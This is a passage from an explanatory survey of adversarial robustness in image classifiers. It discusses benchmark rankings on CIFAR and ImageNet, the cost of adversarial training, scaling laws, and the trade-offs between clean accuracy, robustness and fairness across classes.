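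Some rankings instead put a MeanSparse version of the same network first, with 75.28% robust and 93.60% clean accuracy. MeanSparse modifies a trained model so that it replaces an internal feature with its average value when the two are close, which is meant to remove the small variations that attackers exploit. The 75.28% comes from AutoAttack, but it isn't the best estimate of the model's robustness. Replacing a range of values with a single one also makes the gradient zero over that range. RobustBench reports that PGD with BPDA, which works around the zero gradient, lowers the score to 73.10%, below that of the original network.

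The same thing happened to two other MeanSparse models, including one on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 classes. It also happened to a model with an added neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. PGD succeeded in that case when it was computed on the original model and transferred to the modified one.

| Test set and added component | Original model | Modified model, AutoAttack | Modified model, best known attack |
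|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10, neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases the component seemed to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under an attack that accounted for the component. RobustBench marks the neural ODE result as potentially unreliable but not the MeanSparse results, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a result is reliable. Readers should use the leaderboard's column for the best known robust accuracy, which also determines the ranking.

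ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, is harder, and its usual L∞ budget is only 4/255. In May 2026, MIMIR Swin-L ranked first on the list of models that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, with 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy. Another Swin-L model was second, with 59.56% robust and 78.92% clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 0% robust and 76.52% clean accuracy.

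The top two ImageNet models on RobustBench are 0.12 points apart, a difference of six pictures in a test set of 5,000. The choice of pictures can matter much more than that. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report an AutoAttack score of 62.3% for the second-placed model on a random sample of 1,000 pictures. With a sample of that size, chance alone can easily move the score by 3 points either way.

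### Do newer attacks lower the scores?

Testing at one budget doesn't show how a model behaves at others. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to each input that causes an error. If the smallest change for an image is 6/255, the image counts as robust at a budget of 4/255 and broken at 8/255. One run of the attack therefore estimates robust accuracy at every budget.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several minimum-norm attacks into ensembles. They measured computation in queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the model, and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack brought the most improvement per query. They built the ensembles using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each.

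Under the L∞ norm, the new attacks did not generally lower the scores. At the standard budgets, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 5 of the 13 models but was 0.2 points weaker on average, even with 12,000 queries per picture. The two strongest CIFAR-10 models tested each scored 67.8% under AutoAttack, and 67.9% and 67.8% under the ensemble. This is modest evidence that AutoAttack is close to the limit of what gradient attacks can do on ordinary adversarially trained models. But Scionis and colleagues did not test the top two CIFAR-10 models or the leading ImageNet model.

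Under the L2 norm, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and gave scores 1.5 points lower on average. The largest drop was on an ImageNet model, from 20.3% to 15.5%. But none of the 13 models was trained specifically against L2 attacks. The four models that were had all been used, along with 13 others, to build the ensembles, and their scores hardly changed. The L2 result therefore mostly corrects the scores of models that were not trained for this kind of attack.

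The choice of budget and norm had a larger effect on the rankings. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved by at least five places as the L2 budget varied. The model that ranked first under L∞ across all budgets came between 13th and 16th under the other three norms tested.

Minimum-norm ensembles can't replace adaptive evaluation, because every attack in them follows the model's gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles don't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. MeanSparse is presumably one of these defences.

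## What does adversarial training cost in compute and data?

Each step of adversarial training includes an attack on the current model, and the attack takes most of the computation. The method also needs much more data than ordinary training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but the top model in its robustness ranking was trained on 500 million samples, most of them computer-generated.

### Counting one training step

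The forward pass, in which the network computes its outputs for a batch of pictures, is a convenient unit of compute. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about twice as much compute, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the signals between layers. Each training step therefore takes about as much compute as three forward passes. An attack changes only the picture, so its backward passes need no weight gradients and take about half as much compute as those in ordinary training.

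Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used this unit to count the cost of a training step with ten steps of PGD and the TRADES loss:

| Part of the step | Work | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Forward pass on the unaltered pictures, for comparison | 1 |
| Attack | Ten PGD steps, each with a forward pass and a cheap backward pass | 20 |
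| Weight update | Forward passes on the unaltered and altered pictures | 2 |
| Weight update | Full backward pass through both sets of pictures | 4 |
| Total | | 27 |

The total is nine times the cost of an ordinary step, and the attack accounts for 21 of the 27 units. (Reusing the first forward pass in the weight update would save one unit.)

The original method of Mądry and colleagues needs less computation because its loss doesn't include the unaltered pictures. With K attack steps, it takes as much computation as 2K + 3 forward passes, which is about 5.7 times as much as an ordinary training step for K = 7 and 7.7 times as much for K = 10. The obvious way to save computation is to take fewer attack steps.

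### Free and fast training

"Free" adversarial training, which Ali Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a single backward pass to compute gradients for both the weights and the image. The software updates the model with the first and the attack with the second, then repeats the process on the same batch. If it trains on each batch eight times and makes an eighth as many passes through the data, it uses about as much compute as ordinary training. However, each attack step is slightly out of date, because the weights have changed since the software computed its gradient.

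"Fast" adversarial training, from a 2020 paper by Eric Wong and colleagues, takes a single FGSM step from a random starting point. Each training step then uses as much compute as five forward passes, or 1.7 times as much as an ordinary training step.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, compared these methods with their own on CIFAR-10, using a small network called PreActResNet-18. The costs below follow from the count above:

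| Method | Cost per weight update, relative to ordinary training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 92.9% | 0% |
| Free | 1 | 77.5% | 42.2% |
| Fast, with random start | 1.7 | 82.6% | 42.5% |
| SORA | 1.7 | 79.9% | 43.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 7.7 | 79.4% | 46.2% |

On this network, the methods that use less compute lose only two to four points of robust accuracy. But single-step training can fail completely through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly drops to almost zero, often within one pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM rises. When Teymourian and colleagues applied fast training to a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the network ended with 84.1% clean accuracy, 92.1% under FGSM and 0.1% under ten-step PGD.

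This happens because the training attack always moves the pixels by a similar, large amount, so the model can lower its loss by classifying images correctly after changes of that size while still misclassifying them after smaller ones. One model trained on plain FGSM steps had 91.3% accuracy against FGSM changes of 5/255 but only 38.2% against changes of 3/255. PGD, which can stop anywhere within the budget, cut its accuracy to 0.2% at 3/255.

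Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the original images. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of these examples.

A random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. On a third network, ResNet-18, fast training averaged 14.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Those figures would fit one run reaching about 42% and two collapsing.

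### SORA and the cost of tuning

SORA is a single-step method that adjusts the size of its step during training. The backward pass for the weight update can also give the gradient at the altered picture for almost no extra cost. If the loss rises in a nearly straight line, this gradient agrees with the one that produced the attack. If the two disagree, the loss surface is curved and a large step may overshoot. SORA keeps a running average v of the agreement, which is 1 for a straight line, and sets the largest step for the next batch to

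α* = 0.02 / (1 − v), up to a maximum of 2ε

For a budget of 8/255, the step size is capped at about 0.063. If v is 0.9, the formula gives 0.2, so the cap applies. If v falls to 0.5, the largest step, α*, is 0.04. The method then gives each pixel a random step between zero and α*, so that the model can't adapt to one fixed distance.

SORA needs two forward and two backward passes per batch, compared with eleven of each for ten-step PGD, but its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 2.3 points lower. Teymourian and colleagues also report that a competing method, ELLE, takes twice as long to train as SORA and uses three times as much memory. On CIFAR-10, SORA is no more robust than N-FGSM, an earlier single-step method that adds more noise and scored 44.0%. SORA did much better than N-FGSM on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of colon tissue, scoring 35.5% under AutoAttack compared with 1.9%.

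The researchers argue that many fast methods "hide large tuning costs", because users may need several training runs to find settings that avoid collapse. By the count above, five single-step runs use slightly more compute than one run with ten-step PGD, so a short search cancels the saving. A smaller step greatly improves N-FGSM's score on PathMNIST, to 37.1% under ten-step PGD, but lowers its CIFAR-10 score from 48.7% to 39.8%.

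This is a good argument, but it applies to SORA too. Teymourian and colleagues chose two of SORA's three settings using PathMNIST, the dataset where it beats its rivals by the widest margin. Across the 27 combinations they tried there, its accuracy under ten-step PGD ranged from 19.9% to 46.9%. The chosen combination gave 45.6%, hardly better than ELLE's 44.2% after tuning. The result on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, is more convincing because they did not tune SORA on it. SORA scored 18.6% there, compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM and 17.2% for AAER, which suppresses abnormal examples.

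### Why robustness needs more data

An example shows why a model may need more data to be robust than to be accurate. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers. Each number averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 5. A learner flips the sign of the training examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.5.

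| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 99.99% | almost 0% |
| 5 | almost 100% | a little over 50% |
| 10 | almost 100% | over 99% |

Weights learned from one training example are mostly noise. On an unaltered input this noise largely cancels out, so the small useful part of each weight is enough. But an attacker benefits from the absolute size of every weight, which averages about 4 after one example, although the ideal weight is 1. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise.

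Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved a general version in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their Gaussian example, the noise grows slowly with the number of input dimensions d. One training example is enough for good clean accuracy for any d, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d with any learning method. Real images are not Gaussian, so the theorem doesn't give the number of examples a neural network needs, but it does show that a better training algorithm cannot always make up for too little data.

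### Robust overfitting and generated pictures

A shortage of data also affects training. In 2020, Leslie Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls after a certain point even though the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it also affects training with multi-step attacks, and it does not reduce robustness to zero. Lin argues that both failures, like ordinary overfitting, come from memorising particular training patterns too closely.

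One can stop training before the decline, but more data allows training to go on usefully for longer. Zekai Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model in 2023 to generate additional pictures. The generator itself needed no extra real pictures. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. They list these results for CIFAR-10:

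| Generated pictures | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 800 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The networks and training lengths differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of the data. Still, doubling the training on one million pictures added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy, while the run with 20 million pictures and three times as many epochs scored another 3.3 points higher.

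It is less clear why images from a generator trained only on the original dataset help so much. Researchers have mostly credited the images' quality, but Huang and colleagues suggest that quality may not be the main reason. They point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

Their own method also uses the diffusion model's internal activations. During adversarial training, they add a little noise to each unaltered picture, run it through the frozen diffusion model and record the activations. They then add a loss term that is lower when the classifier's internal response to the attacked picture resembles those activations. The diffusion model isn't needed after training, so it doesn't slow the classifier down in use.

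The extra term raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 points without generated pictures, 0.7 points with one million and 0.6 points with 20 million, which suggests that the two uses of the diffusion model partly overlap. On ImageNet, with generated pictures, the gains were 2.1 points for one network and 0.7 for another. Clean accuracy rose in every case. When the researchers replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy pictures, robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% of training without the extra term. The benefit therefore does not come simply from features learned on noisy pictures.

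### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much larger models and more generated data can improve robustness. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. The pictures came from seven generator settings, whose quality was measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance). FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is 0 for a perfect match. It ranged from 35.5 for the worst setting to 1.65 for the best. The models saw almost every picture only once, so the results reflect the value of new data.

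The researchers fitted several formulas to the results. The main one predicts the test loss under attack, L, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training samples, D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. For perfect data, the fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Worse data multiply E by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^−0.28, so E is 0.56 even with the best generator. A separate linear fit gives an accuracy of about 1.26 − 0.75L, where L is the loss.

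Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the size of the model and D is the size of the dataset. According to the formula, N and D should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should be about three times as large. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A model with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation.

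The researchers' best model has 366 million parameters and reached the 73.71% that still leads the CIFAR-10 ranking. Its training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. The run used 500 million samples but only 300 million different generated pictures, 100 million from each of three generators. Training went through two of these sets just under one and a half times and the third just under twice, because the researchers also mixed in one real CIFAR-10 picture for every seven generated ones.

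Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, claim comparable robustness with about 35% of the training operations and 15% of the data. They add random noise to each image and then smooth it with a filter that preserves edges, both in training and in use. But standard AutoAttack is unreliable for randomised models. Under a version that uses Expectation over Transformation, the score of one of their small models fell from 67.2% to 62.4%. This is still higher than the same network's 58.3% under standard AutoAttack without noise and filtering, but a fair comparison of training compute and data needs scores from the stronger attack.

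### The plateau near 90%

With unlimited computation and perfect data, the first two terms of the scaling formula vanish and the loss settles at 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With the best generator in the study, the remaining loss is 0.56, which would limit robust accuracy to about 84%.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the missing 10% came from a flaw in their formula or in the test. They took the 2,629 test pictures that their best model misclassified, either with or without AutoAttack's changes. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions, and GPT-4 labelled the pictures as well.

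People averaged about 64% accuracy on the 2,629 hard attacked pictures. If they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The same people did about 25 points better on the unaltered versions of the hard pictures, so the attack caused much of the difficulty, but they still mislabelled more than one in ten of the unaltered versions.

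The researchers classed an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like a clear picture of something else, and most labellers made the same mistake as the model. For example, one attacked picture of a horse looked like a dog. The rest showed nothing recognisable. Excluding the 727 pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

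This is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what a small picture shows. A model that labels such a picture by what it now looks like has not really made a mistake, although the benchmark counts it as one. The share of such pictures is uncertain because the estimate is based on three people and a rule for discounting lucky guesses.

The close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau is weaker evidence. The attacks targeted the model rather than the people, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness. In earlier work, attacks on more robust networks fooled people more often, so the figure also depends on which model the researchers attacked.

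### Can the curve be trusted?

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect generated data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors of the time. With the constants in their formula, the best use of that compute would be to train a model with about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion pictures, which gives a calculated accuracy of about 89%.

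The formula predicts well near the data it was fitted to, and it matched results from two generator settings that the researchers had left out of the fit. For the record run, which used about six times as many operations as the largest run in the fit, it predicts about 74% accuracy under 40-step PGD. AutoAttack scores are usually about one point lower, so the run's actual AutoAttack score of 73.71% was slightly better than predicted.

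10³⁰ operations is nearly nine orders of magnitude more than the record run used, whereas the fitted runs span only about three. The researchers' three formulas already disagree at 10²⁵ operations. For one of the better generators, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The most optimistic formula has no term for loss that can never go away, so it predicts no plateau. The plateau in the other two depends partly on the choice to include such a term.

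Small errors also matter far more near a plateau. A second formula puts the remaining loss for perfect data at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the limit to about 87%, so no amount of computation would reach 89%. The figure of 10³⁰ suggests only that the present recipe becomes impractical long before it reaches 90%, since a better training method would change the curve.

Predictions for the next tenfold increase in computation are much more reliable. With the best generator in the study, the formula implies that ten times the computation of the record run would add a little over two percentage points of robust accuracy, and another tenfold increase would add slightly less than two.

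## How much ordinary accuracy does robustness cost?

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. The extra computation and data are needed during training, but the lost accuracy affects users for as long as the model is in use, even if nobody attacks it.

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy without saying how accurate the same network would be after ordinary training. To supply the missing figure, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary ones, under four threat models. The size of the loss depends heavily on which ordinary model serves as the reference. The gaps below are averages in percentage points:

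| Test set and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to a matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

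The best ordinary models often have better architectures than adversarially trained ones, so comparing against them overstates the effect of adversarial training on accuracy. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but Bunzel found a published result for the exact architecture of only 90 models. Another 94 are compared with a related architecture, and two have no match.

The CIFAR-100 proxies look wrong. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its reference. That implies a reference of 95.34%, the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. The largest CIFAR-100 gap, 34.48 points, is exactly the difference between 95.34% and the 60.86% of an older robust model, which suggests the same mistake. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the top model's real loss is probably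 closer to 6 points than to 20. The average of 13.96 points from exact matches is safer than 17.47, though it comes from only ten models.

On ImageNet every match is exact, but the references come from older training recipes. Better recipes exist for some of these networks and would probably widen the gap. Some of the study's captions are also careless: one gives the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model as 64% or less, although the average in the tables is 87.49%. The tables are more reliable, and their figures for the leading CIFAR-10 model match the leaderboard's.

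Averages over models from 2018 to 2024 also hide progress. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under L∞ average 93.65% clean accuracy, only about 2 points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which scores 96.0%. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust average 74.87%, about 6 points below the same ordinary network. These comparisons are rough, since many of the robust models are larger and had more training data. Even the 2-point loss on CIFAR-10 can matter, because it raises the error rate from 4% to 6.35%, so users would see about 59% more mistakes.

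### An example where the loss is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The many weak features are random numbers, each with an average shifted slightly towards the label.

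Suppose there are 1,000 weak features, each with unit variance and a mean of 3/√1000, or about 0.095, in the direction of the label. A single weak feature has the right sign 54% of the time. The average of all 1,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.032. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by twice that mean, or about 0.19, can move the average from three standard deviations on the correct side of zero to three on the wrong side, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. The same shift reduces the strong feature from 1 to 0.81 at worst. Its sign doesn't change, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature remains 95% accurate.

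| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | about 99.9% | about 0.1% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. If a classifier is right on 99% of unaltered inputs and the strong feature is wrong on 5% of them, the classifier must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of that 5%. An attacker can take an input whose strong feature is right and reverse the lean of its weak features, which makes it look just like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier will then follow the misleading weak features at least four-fifths of the time. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs with a correct strong feature, or 19% of all inputs. Counting the other 5% doesn't raise the limit. By the same reasoning, 96% accuracy on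 unaltered inputs limits robust accuracy to 76%.

In the earlier example with 10,000 numbers per input, a learner needed only a few more training examples to become robust. More data would not remove the conflict here, because even a learner that knows the true distribution must choose between clean accuracy and robustness. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified kind of neural network, which loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case.

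Experiments on real images partly fit this account. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, presumably because the adversarial examples acted as extra training data. As the training set grew, this gain shrank, and adversarial training eventually lowered clean accuracy. This pattern is consistent with ordinary training needing plenty of data to exploit weak features, but it does not prove that accuracy and robustness conflict on real images as they do in the artificial task.

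### Are real pictures like the example?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness are not inherently at odds. They measured the L∞ distance between each picture and the nearest picture of a different class. The closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes were 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual limit on perturbations of 0.031. In each of three other datasets, the closest pair was more than twice its usual limit apart, after the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

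If classes are this far apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly robust. Suppose a picture of a dog is at least 0.212 from any picture of a cat. After a change of 0.031, it is still within 0.031 of the dogs and at least 0.181 from the cats, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification and comes from current training methods.

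Their measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a finite sample can look well separated even when the underlying classes overlap. Suppose 10,000 inputs were drawn from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, each with 1,000 random features. Any two inputs from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature. The attacker's budget is only 0.19, so the sample would easily pass the separation test, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict in this task. Human vision is better evidence that accurate, robust classifiers exist, since people usually recognise a picture after a small change.

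However, a model may not be able to learn a robust classifier even if one exists. Using the nearest-class rule requires knowing everything that counts as a dog or a cat, but a learning algorithm gets only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. An ordinary learning algorithm reaches 100% clean accuracy on all of them, but the paper proves that every possible learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy, hardly better than guessing. In these tasks, one fragile feature always reveals the label. The robust features also determine the label, but through a rule that the algorithm can't work out from its sample.

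The results of Yang and colleagues also point to a problem of learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training pictures and about 93% of attacked ones. On new pictures, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was evidently large enough to fit both the unaltered and the attacked training pictures, but what it learned did not fully carry over to new ones.

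They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of one robust method from 92.4% to 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training with dropout. The method's accuracy under ten-step PGD also rose, from 51.4% to 55.2%. Dropout helped much less on CIFAR-10, where the best robust method reached 86.4% clean accuracy, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training.

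### Does the definition of robustness cause the loss?

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the accuracy loss to the training objective. Suppose a blurry picture x has a 90% chance of showing a cat, and a slightly different picture x′, within the perturbation budget, has a 60% chance. An ideal model would output those two probabilities. But adversarial training compares the output at x′ with the label distribution at x, so it penalises the model for answering 60% at x′ instead of 90%. When x′ is itself a training picture, it also penalises the model for answering 90% at x instead of 60%. The model therefore learns probabilities that vary too little between neighbouring inputs.

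Pang and colleagues propose an objective called SCORE (self-consistent robust error), which compares the model's output at x′ with the true probabilities at x′. A model that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has zero error. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real pictures, so the researchers minimise an upper bound on the error instead. In practice, they keep adversarial training or TRADES but measure the difference between probabilities by squared error instead of the usual logarithmic measure.

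On CIFAR-10, with a small network and no generated images, the change raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 81.5% to 83.5% and left its AutoAttack accuracy almost the same. With a large network and one million generated images, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 64.0%, compared with 60.5% for an earlier method with nearly equal robustness. The CIFAR-100 gain is harder to attribute to the change because the weight on stability, the batch size and the length of training also differed.

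These gains are real but modest. If every picture had one certain label that stayed the same under any change within the attacker's budget, SCORE and the usual error would be identical. The explanation therefore depends on ambiguous pictures, which fits poorly with the claim that real classes are far apart. SCORE also does not remove the trade-off in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. There, shifting the weak features changes which label is most probable, so a model that outputs the true probabilities has no error under SCORE but still gives the wrong label under attack almost every time. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice, which they attribute to limited data.

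Preetum Nakkiran suggested another explanation, recounted in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026). A robust classifier may need to be more complex than an ordinary one, so networks that are too simple lose accuracy. This fits the scaling results for larger models, just as the gains from generated images fit the idea that training data are too scarce. At least some of the loss on CIFAR-10 was avoidable, because newer models have better ordinary and robust accuracy. No one knows how much of the loss would remain with unlimited data and a large enough network. The theorems settle this for artificial tasks, but no one has shown which of those tasks real images resemble.

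### Mixing a robust and an ordinary model

A defender can reduce the loss without settling the theory, by running an ordinary model and a robust one together. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, build on the observation that robust models tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Their method averages the two models' probabilities:

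mixed probability = (1 − α) · ordinary + α · robust

The robust model's weight, α, is at least one half. The ordinary model puts all its probability on one class, because its confidence under attack does not indicate whether it is right. When the models disagree, the robust model's answer prevails only if the robust model gives it a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than the probability it gives the ordinary model's answer.

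For example, if α is 0.8, the robust model needs a lead of 0.25 to override the ordinary model. On an unaltered picture of a cat, it might wrongly give "dog" a probability of 0.45 and "cat" 0.35. The lead is only 0.10, so the ordinary model's "cat" wins by 0.48 to 0.36. If an attack then changes the ordinary model's answer to "dog", the robust model might still give "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.15. Its lead of 0.45 is enough, and "cat" wins by 0.48 to 0.32.

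MixedNUTS also transforms the robust model's scores before mixing, making confident answers more confident and hesitant answers less confident. Choosing the transformation's three settings and α takes one run of attacks on a small set of pictures, then a search of about ten seconds on a laptop. Neither model needs retraining, and the defender can later shift the balance between clean and robust accuracy by repeating the search.

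On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the robust model alone and 0.87 points less robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it made 29% fewer errors on unaltered images and 5% more under attack. On ImageNet, it made 12% fewer and 3% more. The mixture is slightly less robust because the robust model must now give the right answer a clear lead over the others, where before it only had to rank it first.

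Bai and colleagues' method forces the ordinary model to full confidence, which removes its gradient. They adapted AutoAttack to the method, which makes their results more credible, though an attack designed by a defence's own developers is not a strong guarantee. The ordinary models also had extra training data, so part of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the data. The defender has to run both models on every input, which takes at least 25% more computation than running the robust model alone. In VanillaBench, the CIFAR-10 model closest to the best ordinary accuracy under L∞ is a mixture of this general kind, and it is still 4.27 points behind.

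### Which classes lose most?

An average loss can hide a much larger one in some classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD and counted the errors by class:

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
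| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training raised the clean error by 23.5 points on cats but only 4.3 points on cars, although the dataset has equally many pictures of each. Cats also gained the least robustness. However, both errors roughly tripled, and the error on cars rose slightly more in proportion. Much of the disparity could therefore come from a general loss of accuracy that makes every existing weakness worse.

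Xu and colleagues used a simple model to argue that adversarial training also shifts errors from one class to another. Suppose a classifier separates two classes using a single number. That number has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first class, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in the second. The best boundary for ordinary accuracy is at about −0.34, which gives error rates of 4.8% for the first class and 12.1% for the second.

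An attacker who can move each input by 1 in effect moves the two means to −1 and 1. The best boundary is then at about 0.24, closer to the centre of the wide class. On unaltered inputs, the narrow class's error rate falls to 1.3% and that of the wide class, the harder one, rises to 18.9%. The average rises only from 8.5% to 10.1% because the narrow class's improvement partly offsets the wide class's loss. This plausibly explains part of the CIFAR-10 result, but not all of it, since the easier classes there got worse too.

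*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found similar gaps between classes across datasets and architectures, and attributes them partly to classes that share features with other classes, as cats and dogs presumably do. Giving the weaker classes more weight in the loss reduced the gaps but lowered overall accuracy or robustness. Some later methods adjust the strength of the training attack for each class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) instead adjusts, for each class, the probabilities that a robust teacher model passes to a smaller one.

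*FERD* (2025) still describes large differences between classes as an inevitable result of improving overall robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) offers a way to measure these differences in an existing model without attacking or retraining it. This would be useful for a system that reads road signs, for example, because a good average could hide one sign that the model often misreads.

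## Why does robustness have to be renewed?

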